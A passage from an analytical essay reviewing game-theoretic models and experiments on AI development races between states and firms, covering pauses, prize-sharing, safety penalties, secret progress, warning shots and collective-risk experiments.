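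A pause is easier when luck plays a larger part in the race, because cutting safety then gives less of an advantage. If σ doubles to 0.2, the two thresholds at parity fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. If W falls to 0.7 instead, they fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium looks limited now but is growing as people take loss of control more seriously.

The model makes a pause very attractive, though, by assuming that somebody still builds superintelligence afterwards and that it is certain to be safe. A real pause might end before anyone had worked out how to control such a system, and states would then have given up speed for much less benefit than the model assumes.

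### When a rival is going to race anyway

In Roussel's model, enough fear of catastrophe can make a state pause alone, because it might still win, and its AI would then be safe. In the earlier example, pausing alone helps because a second racer adds ten percentage points to the risk.

Abraham and colleagues assume that if either country accelerates, both face the full expected harm from a catastrophe, so holding back alone doesn't help at all. A country whose rival is accelerating may as well try to finish first. Mutual acceleration therefore stays stable however terrible the catastrophe would be. Recognizing the danger can make a mutual pause possible, but it can't get countries out of a race unless they change course together.

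The report finds that a mutual pause is also stable when the shared harm from accelerating is above a threshold. Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a careful country has a 25% chance of beating one that accelerates. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of coming first. Accelerating alone raises that chance to 75%, a gain worth 2 (25% of the difference between 10 and 2). If the shared harm is below 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2, they are in a trust game, which the report calls a coordination game.

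*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has a similar threshold, but it doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because a pause in that paper means nobody builds superintelligence and so nobody loses. In Roussel's model, one side still wins and the other loses after a pause, which is why W matters so much. A government terrified of coming second might therefore accept a lasting halt more easily than a temporary one, provided it trusted the halt to last. It would also have to give up any hope of winning.

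In a second version of Abraham and colleagues' model, a mutual pause is easier to maintain while AGI still seems far off. Countries earn returns from ordinary AI, and AGI might arrive in any round. Suppose a country would gain 1 by being the only one accelerating when AGI arrived, even after counting the danger. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a mutual pause holds as long as careful development earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, careful development has to earn at least 1 more.

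In a model by another RAND researcher, cooperation also depends on shared danger. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a game between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both sides end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes makes this worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes existential risks that build up over time.

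### Whether seeing the danger means seeing the prize

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium becomes more plausible as perceived C rises, if the other variables stay the same. Aschenbrenner objects that the other variables will change, because governments that see the danger will also recognize the prize for winning. *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of his 2024 *Situational Awareness* essays, explains why that prize could be military dominance.

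The essay's main comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition had a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI systems would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. They might find hidden submarines and shoot down incoming missiles, which would leave even a nuclear power defenceless.

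The earlier example can be used to test the objection. The thresholds are 0.5 and 1.7 when W = 0.6, and 1.5 and 3.5 when W = 1. A government that believes W is 0.6 and C is 0.4 will race. If it then learns more about superintelligence and raises C to 1.4 while W stays at 0.6, it is in a trust game and might pause. But if it also concludes that the winner takes everything, W rises to 1 and the lower threshold to 1.5, so it keeps racing even though its fear of catastrophe has more than tripled.

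This has a limit, because W can't exceed 1 and C has no maximum. In the example, a government that puts C above 3.5 pauses whatever value it gives W.

This limit on Aschenbrenner's objection may not hold if the prize grows. The models set the value of a safe win at 1 and measure C against it, so if winning is worth twice as much, C halves. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The post's author replies that government leaders probably aren't thinking about life extension, though the heads of AI labs might be. If so, lab heads could be harder to slow down than governments, even if they understand the danger better.

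In reply to the case for racing, Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but they argue that this makes racing more dangerous. An AI that could defeat every other military could also defeat its builder's, so losing control of it would be a disaster. A decisive advantage also probably requires very fast progress, since other countries could otherwise keep up or step in before anyone became dominant. Fast progress makes losing control more likely because it leaves little time to find new methods of control when the old ones stop working.

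If they are right, a government that comes to believe in the prize should also raise its estimate of the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in the example doubles, to 40% if one side races and 60% if both do. With W = 1, the thresholds then fall to 0.25 and 1. The government that put C at 1.4 and kept racing would now pause, even though it still thinks the winner takes everything. This is a strong logical answer to Aschenbrenner, but it is weaker as a prediction, because a government could easily believe in the prize and not in the danger.

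Katzke and Futerman identify two further dangers of racing. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose might attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. Whoever controlled a superintelligence could also use it to seize power at home, so an American victory might end the country's democracy. This second danger should make winning less attractive to most citizens, though perhaps not to the few who expect to be in control.

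Aschenbrenner also argues that any agreement would be too easy to break. The arms control treaties of the 1980s left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so a secret programme to build more would have changed little. With superintelligence, Aschenbrenner argues, a lead of months could be decisive, so the temptation to cheat would be too great. But in a trust game, a state that believes its rival is keeping the agreement isn't tempted to cheat, because it thinks it would be too likely to be ruined by its own AI. Katzke and Futerman suspect that people who insist on near-perfect verification are picturing a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner's worry still applies to any state that puts C much lower than the others do.

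Aschenbrenner wants the democracies to build a lead of perhaps two years rather than negotiate a treaty between equals. Once they were clearly going to win, they would promise not to interfere in their rivals' affairs and would share the benefits, in return for limits on who could build superintelligence. In these models, that promise would lower W. China would have less reason to race if it believed the promise now, but such a promise is hard to believe from a country openly trying to become dominant. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to the essays, argues that their national-security framing makes the dangerous world they describe more likely.

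### Whether the winner would dominate

The case for racing is much weaker if W is low. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. (Dung also co-wrote the papers by Roussel and Rendall, so the three papers are not independent.) Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. An AI at level 30 might overwhelm a country whose AI is at level 15, but that doesn't mean it could overwhelm one at level 29. The winner might need an enormous lead, which several things could prevent.

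Catching up may be easier than staying in front, partly because a laggard can train its models on the outputs of the leader's models. It can also steal from the leader. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five protects against the most determined efforts of a powerful state. If theft fails, a desperate rival could turn to sabotage or missiles. Even a country with the best AI would have to manufacture weapons in large numbers, which takes time.

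A rapid feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems is the obvious way to get an enormous lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this would also make loss of control more likely, and that a country that lost control of its AI would not dominate others. They admit that none of these arguments is conclusive. For example, AI might improve cybersecurity enough to stop the thefts, and nobody knows how drastically a losing country would react.

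Nuclear weapons matter most here, since a country that can still retaliate is hard to subjugate. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that countermeasures could protect these weapons even from a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite his argument but point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to use their nuclear weapons in a crisis.

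Leaders act on the W they perceive, as they do with C. Rendall and colleagues report that Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies a W of about 1. Even if Fearon is right, leaders who don't believe it will still race as if the winner took everything.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum sum up their argument with a set of payoffs. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint gives each side 3, racing alone gives 4, a mutual race gives each side 2, and holding back alone gives 0. They lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the winner might not dominate. Racing alone is then worth no more than mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

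But with these numbers a state never loses anything by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether it races or not, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Even a slight doubt about the rival therefore makes racing the better choice. If racing alone were worth 2, a state would do better to hold back whenever it was more than 50% sure that its rival would too. They say that the numbers are crude and that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, which would strengthen their case.

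They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because holding back makes a rival less likely to race, while racing may convince the rival that it has to race too.

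## Models of races already under way

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines the case that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open, in which the rival is certain to race. He concludes that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy a dangerous AI. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time, and find that enough danger can make them slow down together. In both models a catastrophe ruins everyone, so that assumption can't explain why the conclusions differ.

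### How the cost of ruin cancels out

In Tan's model, two players can each deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and produces a value V, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share S. With probability 1 − π it is unsafe, and each player loses D. The expected payoffs are:

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

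Each player deploys once leading is worth more than following. The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out. The players therefore deploy as soon as V reaches I/((1 − 2S)π), regardless of D.

Suppose AGI costs 1 to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the leader gains 10 and the follower gains nothing, and if it isn't, each player loses 100. The leader then expects 8 − 20 − 1 = −13 and the follower expects −20, so leading is better by 7. If each player would lose 1,000 instead of 100, the leader expects −193 and the follower −200, so leading is still better by 7.

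With these numbers, the players deploy once AGI is worth 1.25, although the risk isn't worth taking, even for the leader, until AGI is worth 26.25. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If the loss from ruin is raised to 1,000, the top of the range rises to about 251, but the players still deploy at 1.25.

This result holds only if the follower gets almost nothing (S close to 0), which Tan expects because the first AGI would dominate every field. The rival must also be going to race anyway, and Tan treats its acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". Each player therefore compares deploying its own AGI with letting the rival deploy one that is just as dangerous. The comparison leaves out the case where nobody deploys. Both players would then get 0, so a player who expected its rival to wait would have no reason to accept −13.

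Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive, so the harm from nuclear war counts only against striking. With the same numbers, a first strike would have to be worth 26.25 to make sense, and that threshold rises with the harm from war.

The cancellation is exact only if both players' AGIs are equally safe. Suppose each player thinks its own AGI is 80% safe and its rival's only 70%. Following now carries an expected loss of 30, so leading is better by 17. If the loss from ruin is 1,000, leading is better by 107. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It makes the players who most fear catastrophe the most eager to lead, like the runner in Grace's thin-ice example who doesn't trust Bob to be careful. Conversely, a player who thought its rival was the safer developer would hold back more as the danger grew, though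 such developers are probably rare.

### Penalties and shared prizes

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they don't change the payoffs, and proposes two ways to change them. One is a penalty that falls only on whoever deploys, because such a penalty doesn't cancel out. In the example, a penalty of 200 for unsafe AGI, twice what each player would lose in a catastrophe, raises the deployment threshold from 1.25 to 51.25. The higher threshold is the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile when both players' losses are counted.

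Nobody could collect the penalty after human extinction, so developers would have to deposit the money beforehand, for example in escrow. They would lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. Tan accepts that no company or government could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, though a smaller deposit would still raise the threshold somewhat. A player that expected to dominate the world might also be willing to lose the deposit. A national regulator could demand deposits from companies, but nobody could easily demand one from the United States or China.

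The other remedy is to share the prize through a "windfall clause", a promise to redistribute the gains from AGI. If the follower gets half, neither player has any reason to go first. Smaller shares help little. In the example, giving the follower a quarter only raises the threshold from 1.25 to 2.5, and raising it to 51.25 takes a share of about 49%. A worse catastrophe requires a more equal split. For Aschenbrenner's proposal that the winner share its benefits to work in this model, the share would therefore have to be very generous, and the loser would have to believe the promise in advance.

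### Firms that can change speed

Fudenberg and Koh replace the single decision to deploy with a choice of speed at every moment, from 0 (paused) to 1 (racing). Their model also has a safety threshold that advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, and could stand for progress in alignment research or for how well institutions have prepared. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the firms face a hazard, which is the chance per year of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard can rise as capability gets further ahead of safety.

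A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. As an example, let α be 20% a year at full speed, β 10% and g 0.5. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20% − 10% = 10% a year. If both pace themselves to the safety threshold, they move at half speed and their profits grow by 5% a year, without any danger. Racing therefore gains them 5 percentage points of growth a year in exchange for the hazard, and joint pacing is better for both firms if the hazard is above 5% a year. In general, joint pacing beats joint racing when the effective hazard is above (1 − g)(α − β). (The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as the actual, possibly rising, one.)

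Above this cutoff, both firms would be better off if both paced, as both players in a trust game would be better off if both paused. But the firms may still race, because racing remains an equilibrium up to a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 10% a year in the example.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 10% a year | Racing and pacing |
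| Above (1 − g)α | Above 10% a year | Only pacing |

The higher cutoff comes from what a firm gives up by slowing down alone. If a leading firm slows to the speed of the safety threshold while its rival keeps racing, it loses half of its own 20% growth, or 10 points a year. The rival's progress sets it back 10% a year whether it slows down or not, so that doesn't affect the comparison. In return, the firm avoids the danger until the rival catches up, which is worth 10 points of growth only if the hazard is above 10% a year.

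Below the lower cutoff, no agreement to pace forever can last, because either firm can guarantee itself at least the value of a joint race by racing. Between the cutoffs, the firms can deter each other from racing, because each sees the other's progress and will race if the other does, and both would lose from the race. But if both are already racing, neither gains by slowing down alone.

Fudenberg and Koh use a stricter test of equilibrium than the earlier models. Each firm's choice has to depend only on the current state of the race, and it has to make sense from every position the firms could reach, including those where one is ahead. This requirement rules out racing above the upper cutoff. Under the usual test, two level firms could stay stuck in a race however high the hazard, because if one is going to race regardless, the other can't reduce the danger by slowing down.

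The cutoffs in the example are high. A hazard of 5% a year adds up to a 39% chance of disaster over ten years, and 10% a year adds up to 63%. A 10% chance of catastrophe spread over ten years is a hazard of only about 1% a year, which is low enough that only racing would last. However, the firms in the model care only about profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about other people's losses. Executives who expected to die in the disaster would probably want to slow down at a much lower hazard than the model requires.

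Even firms that follow the pacing strategy may be too late to use it. If capability is already above the safety threshold, existing systems stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. With a hazard of 8% a year and future profits discounted at 15% a year, two equally advanced firms in the example would wait up to about 2.3 years for safety to catch up. If it needed longer, they would keep racing forever.

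Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, since firms give up less by staying within the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall to 2% and 4% a year. This is more encouraging than Stafford and colleagues' finding that safety improvements can tempt states into deploying something dangerous. But in this model neither firm pays for safety research, and racing never slows that research. If racing takes staff and money away from it, as Rendall and colleagues expect, g would fall and pacing would become harder.

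### Whether waiting lowers the danger

The two models reach different conclusions largely because waiting has different effects in each. In Tan's model, waiting does nothing to reduce the danger, because the rival deploys an equally dangerous AGI straight away. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down makes everyone safer for a while, and a firm that keeps pacing can expect its rival to do the same.

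A small change to the earlier example with W = 1 shows how much this matters. There, one racer brought a 20% chance of catastrophe and two brought 30%, so a state that paused alone still reduced the risk. Now suppose that one racer is as dangerous as two, and the chance is 30% in both cases. The payoffs become:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.3C, 0.7 − 0.3C |
| A races | 0.7 − 0.3C, −0.3C | 0.35 − 0.3C, 0.35 − 0.3C |

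If B races, A gains 0.35 by racing too, whatever the value of C. This is Tan's cancellation, and it keeps mutual racing an equilibrium at any C, as in Abraham and colleagues' model. But if B pauses, the catastrophe term C enters A's payoff only if A races, so it doesn't cancel. A then does better to pause if C is above 0.67, which makes a mutual pause an equilibrium too. Tan's argument covers only the right-hand column of the table, where B races.

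Fear of catastrophe still reduces the trust A needs before it pauses, unless A is certain that B will race. At C = 1, A should pause only if it is at least 78% sure that B will. At C = 2 the figure is 47%, and at C = 10 it is 11%.

The models also differ in what a player has to lose. In Tan's model, AGI yields nothing until somebody deploys it, and the follower ends up with almost nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms already earn profits, which continue during a pause but stop if there is a disaster. Their model seems to fit established companies better than it fits governments that fear subjugation, though a company that is losing money and betting everything on a future market is closer to Tan's player.

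Waiting can also work by changing what the rival wants to do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a paper from two months earlier, models firms that can stop but never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race can't go beyond the point where a firm that kept going alone would lose more from the extra danger than it gained from further progress. At that point, either firm can end the race by stopping, because the other will then stop too. In Tan's model, by contrast, a player who stops loses the prize to the rival.

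Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes a case in between, where each lab causes part of the danger. Three labs race through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%. If only one lab slowed to the common rule's pace, the other two would cut the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. In this model, restraint by one lab therefore reduces the risk, but only by about a quarter as much as the common rule would.

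The same model separates the effect of competing for first place from the effect of each lab ignoring most of the harm it does to the others. If arriving early no longer helped a lab win the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If the labs kept competing but each counted all the danger its own research added, the chance would fall only to 33%. This supports the idea that fear of falling behind causes much of the danger, but Gan set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. With a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%, competition accounts for less than half of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two possible orders of removing the causes. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in real labs.

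### What a warning shot could change

Tan predicts that a "warning shot", an AI disaster bad enough to frighten everyone but small enough to survive, would not bring about cooperation on its own, as some people expect. It might persuade the players that ruin would be worse than they had thought, but the harm from ruin cancels out of their decision, so they would deploy at the same point as before. Players who thought themselves safer than their rivals would speed up. In this model, a warning shot helps only if it leads governments to introduce penalties or prize-sharing. Tan adds that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025, while experts were warning of extinction. That fits the cancellation argument, but it also fits the possibility that leaders didn't believe the experts.

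A warning shot might change how likely the players think AGI is to be safe, rather than how bad they think ruin would be. If their estimate fell from 80% to 40%, Tan's own threshold would double from 1.25 to 2.5, because the leader would be less likely to collect the prize. That is still far too low to prevent a reckless deployment. A bigger change could come from what each side learns about the other. Both sides would see a public disaster, and each would know that the other had seen it, so it might create shared recognition that a secret intelligence report couldn't. If the disaster raised C from 1 to 10 in the last example, the confidence each side needed in the other would drop from 78% to 11%.

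In Fudenberg and Koh's model of changing speeds, the effect of a warning shot depends on which cutoff it pushes the firms' estimate of the hazard past. With the example's numbers, raising the estimate from 1% to 3% a year would change nothing. Raising it from 4% to 7% would make pacing possible, but firms already racing might continue. An estimate of 12% would rule racing out, at least under their strict test.

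A frightening event could also prolong a race if it convinced people that they were in danger whether or not they stopped. At the end of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a dangerous technology stays dangerous after development ends. Firms then stop when the proportional gain in profits from further progress falls below the yearly rise in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. For example, with a discount rate of 5% and a hazard of 5% that is rising by one point a year, they stop once another year of progress would add less than 10% to profits. If a disaster persuades them that the hazard is really 15% and still rising at the same rate, they carry on until the gain falls below 5%, because they have less of a future left to protect and a little more danger matters less to them.

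A warning shot is therefore more likely to slow a race if it makes the next step look dangerous than if it makes everyone feel doomed already. Impatience also tends to make a race harder to slow. Growiec and Prettner, whom Tan cites, find that people who see a greater risk of extinction become more impatient and invest less in preventing it. Fudenberg and Koh find that impatient firms are usually harder to keep to a safe pace than patient ones, and never easier.

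### Secret progress

AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they have released. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it. Until deployment, the capability is hidden from the firm's rival and doesn't affect profits or danger. This gives each firm time to race in secret. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the cheating firm has a lead that the rival can't close, because both are now moving at top speed.

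If the hazard is between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. These are the longest lags it can survive in the earlier example (α = 20%, β = 10%, g = 0.5), with a constant hazard and a discount rate of 15%, calculated from their formula:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 1.0 years |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 7% | 4.7 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |

Below 5%, pacing fails whatever the lag, and at 10% or above it can survive any lag. The lags in the table depend on the growth, hazard and discount rates. If all three were ten times as high, the 2.1 years would shrink to about eleven weeks. Secrecy is therefore a bigger obstacle to pacing when AI is advancing quickly.

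In the model, hidden systems are harmless until their owner deploys them, which is unrealistic if a company could lose control of an AI it uses only internally. Secret racing would then be more dangerous for everyone, including the company that cheats, which would face the risk before earning anything from the AI. A company that understood this would be less tempted to cheat.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to embedded outside evaluators such as METR. Gan considers greater openness, with labs publishing every capability finding immediately. None of them can then get ahead, so they slow to the pace that a common rule would set. If they publish after a delay, each has a head start for the length of the delay, and some of the racing returns. Publication would also help foreign rivals, an effect Gan's model leaves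 out.

Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that teams can become more reckless when they know each other's capabilities. Roussel and colleagues expect that uncertainty about the gap would make a moratorium easier in their model too, though they haven't tested this. In both models everyone chooses once, so nobody can respond to what a rival does. In a race that lasts years, a firm that knows a rival's capability can also tell whether the rival is keeping to a safe pace. A firm that knows its rival will soon notice and respond has less to gain by speeding up. Openness is therefore more likely to help when rivals have a safe pace to hold each other to and still have time to react.

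Fast news of a rival's stop can make stopping harder even in a long race, if the rivals barely trust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm suspects its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop, and that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. Two sensible firms might agree to stop on the same day. But if news travels fast, each is tempted to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops.

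In one example, a firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The danger is so extreme (a 63% chance of disaster in the first year, if time is measured in years) that even this little trust can be enough for both firms to stop. If a firm takes three years on average to find out what its rival has done, stopping together is an equilibrium. With a delay of one year it isn't, and every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With a delay of six months, a firm can stop first, because a rational rival will find out and follow soon enough. So a modest improvement in monitoring could make matters worse, while a large one would help.

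Tan expects monitoring to calm a race early on and destabilise it near the end. As long as inspectors can confirm that a rival is years away from AGI, a player has time to be careful. When they report that the rival is almost there, a laggard who expects to lose everything may rush out an unsafe system. Tan recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing, so that the laggard has a reason to wait.

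Learning quickly of a rival's advance helps little if a country can't respond in time. *Agreements Have a Clock (2026)* models a contest between two countries in which one makes a secret advance. It calculates how long the other has to respond by taking the time that country needs to catch up and subtracting the delay in putting a response into effect. The time left to respond shrinks as computing power grows, so monitoring that is fast enough when two countries sign an agreement may be too slow a few years later.

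## Experiments with people playing race and disaster games

Most of the models so far assume that players work out which choice is best for them and make it. Experimenters can check whether real people do this by paying volunteers to play games with similar payoffs. Researchers have also asked officials and experts to act out AI crises, which is more realistic but makes it much harder to tell what caused what.

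### A race in which only the winner could be ruined

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played an online race in pairs. Han also co-wrote *To regulate or not*, the earlier model of developers who imitate success, and received funding from the Future of Life Institute for research on AI races.

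Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company 1 step forward and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they tied. Unsafe moves also paid better within each round.

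Playing Unsafe carried the risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The risk rose with the player's share of Unsafe moves, up to 10%, 60% or 90% for someone who never chose Safe, depending on which version of the game the pair was playing. Only the winner faced this risk, or both players if they tied.

The table shows how many points a player would earn on average if both players stuck to one kind of move throughout a race of average length (nine rounds). The figures come from the payoff formulas in the paper.

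| | 10% version | 60% version | 90% version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, against a Safe rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe, against an Unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe, against a Safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe, against an Unsafe rival | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

In the 10% version, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does, and two players who choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who choose Safe. The 60% and 90% versions are trust games, in which a player should choose Safe only if they are sure enough that their rival will too. They need to be about 68% sure when the maximum risk is 60%, but only 3% sure when it is 90%.

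Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% should therefore have made people much more careful, and Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered that prediction before collecting any data. But from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both versions. The results also didn't support the other preregistered prediction, that people with more appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would choose Unsafe more often.

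Players could change their minds from round to round, so the table overstates how strongly the 90% version rewarded caution. A single Unsafe move was enough to beat somebody who always chose Safe, and in a nine-round race it carried only a 10% risk. A player who stayed just behind a reckless rival could choose Unsafe almost as often at no risk. But a version of the imitation model that allows for these tactics still predicts that Unsafe choices almost vanish at 90%, provided that people reliably copy whatever earns more. To match what people actually did, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume that earnings barely affected which strategies spread. If real developers are this insensitive to their payoffs, the sharp thresholds in the formal models will be a poor guide to their behaviour.

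After seeing the first results, they added the 10% version, in which players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference is hard to interpret because they ran the versions at different times, and 69% of the players in the 10% version were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. After they adjusted for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the differences between versions were no longer statistically significant.

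### What players reacted to

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for either prediction, so they looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that people responded to their rival's last move. In the most detailed analyses, the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Someone who would otherwise have switched half the time would then switch about 65% of the time.

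Patterns found this way are weaker evidence than successful predictions, because searching through enough patterns will turn up some by chance. The preregistered analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. It gives a smaller effect of about 1.3 times, which narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The finding is still believable, because people in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments very often copy the other player's last move.

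The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. That result is barely significant, and it is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. It also depends on the player's own last move, since players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

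Players got ahead by making unsafe moves, so the leaders would tend to be people who liked making them, and the lead itself may not have made them reckless. Still, the result means that the experiment only partly supports the title. It gives better evidence that people respond to a rival's recklessness with their own than that they panic about falling behind.

The difference matters for the first of the two claims about AI races. If a gap itself causes the recklessness, a laggard will cut corners even when the leader is careful, but if the rival's conduct causes it, a visibly careful leader might calm the race down. Unlike AI companies, the players saw their rival's choice, progress and accumulated risk after every round. A company that has to guess how careful its rivals are might assume the worst.

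The volunteers also faced very different conditions from the board of an AI company, with two minutes for each decision and £2 to win. Executives could plausibly copy their rivals too, since players do so in many other games, but there's no reason to expect the same percentages.

The main limitation for the second claim is that the risk was private. A setback cost the winner its earnings but left the rival's alone, so a player who lost the race was safe. We can't tell from the experiment whether players would have slowed down together if a setback had ruined the loser too, or whether each would have become keener to win before a careless rival did, as Tan's model predicts.

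### Disasters that everyone shares

Experiments about climate change come closer to modelling a shared catastrophe. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008. Six players each began with €40, and in each of ten rounds a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everybody kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, there was a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending on the version, that everybody lost all their remaining money.

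A fair share of the target is €20. If the other five players give €20 each, the sixth can give the last €20 and keep €20 for certain, or give nothing and gamble with the full €40. The gamble is worth €4 on average if the risk is 90%, €20 if it is 50% and €36 if it is 10%. Completing the fund is therefore clearly better than gambling at 90%, equal to it at 50% and worse at 10%. But if the other five give nothing, the sixth player can't reach €120 alone and should give nothing either. So at 90%, each player's best choice depends on whether they trust the others to give.

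*Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that people gave more when the risk was high, but most groups still fell slightly short of the target. Even at 90% risk, only about half of the groups reached it. Narrowly missing the target is a particularly bad way to fail, because the players had paid for most of the protection and got none of it.

These groups had something very close to shared recognition. Everybody knew how large the danger was and had good reason to think the others knew it too. They could also see what each person had contributed in the previous round, and nobody stood to gain power over the rest. About half of the groups still failed, although success would have left each player with five times as much, on average, as giving nothing. Shared recognition seems to help, but people also need some confidence that the others will do their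 part and agreement on what each part is.

Talking may provide some of that confidence. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a similar experiment in which groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and how they expected things to go. It attributes the improvement to players who were already willing to contribute and who, once they could communicate, kept contributing when the group fell behind its target. Communication didn't sway determined free riders. If governments behave similarly, talks between Washington and Beijing could help if both sides want to slow down, but would do little to persuade a side that doesn't.

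### Why it matters where the danger begins

Players in Milinski's game knew exactly how much they had to contribute. In experiments published in 2012 and 2014, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when groups of ten don't know this amount. Most groups avoided the disaster when they knew the amount, but when they knew only that it lay somewhere in a wide range, cooperation collapsed and disaster was almost certain. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did much less harm.

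A small change to Milinski's game shows why. If the risk stays at 90% but the target is equally likely to be anything from €60 to €180, the average target is still €120. If all six players give €20, there is an even chance that the fund is too small, and so a 45% chance that they lose everything. The €20 each player has left is therefore worth €11 on average.

If one player gives nothing while the others still give €20 each, the fund drops to €100 and the chance of losing everything rises to 60%. But that player now has €40 at stake instead of €20, and a 40% chance of keeping €40 is worth €16, which is €5 more than the player could expect from giving €20. If everybody reasons this way, the fund is empty and each player has a 10% chance of keeping €40, worth €4.

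When the target is uncertain, the last €20 only shifts the odds a little, whereas with a known target it made the difference between safety and probable ruin. Most of the benefit also goes to other people. The trust game therefore becomes much closer to a prisoner's dilemma, even though the disaster is just as bad as before and everybody still knows about it.

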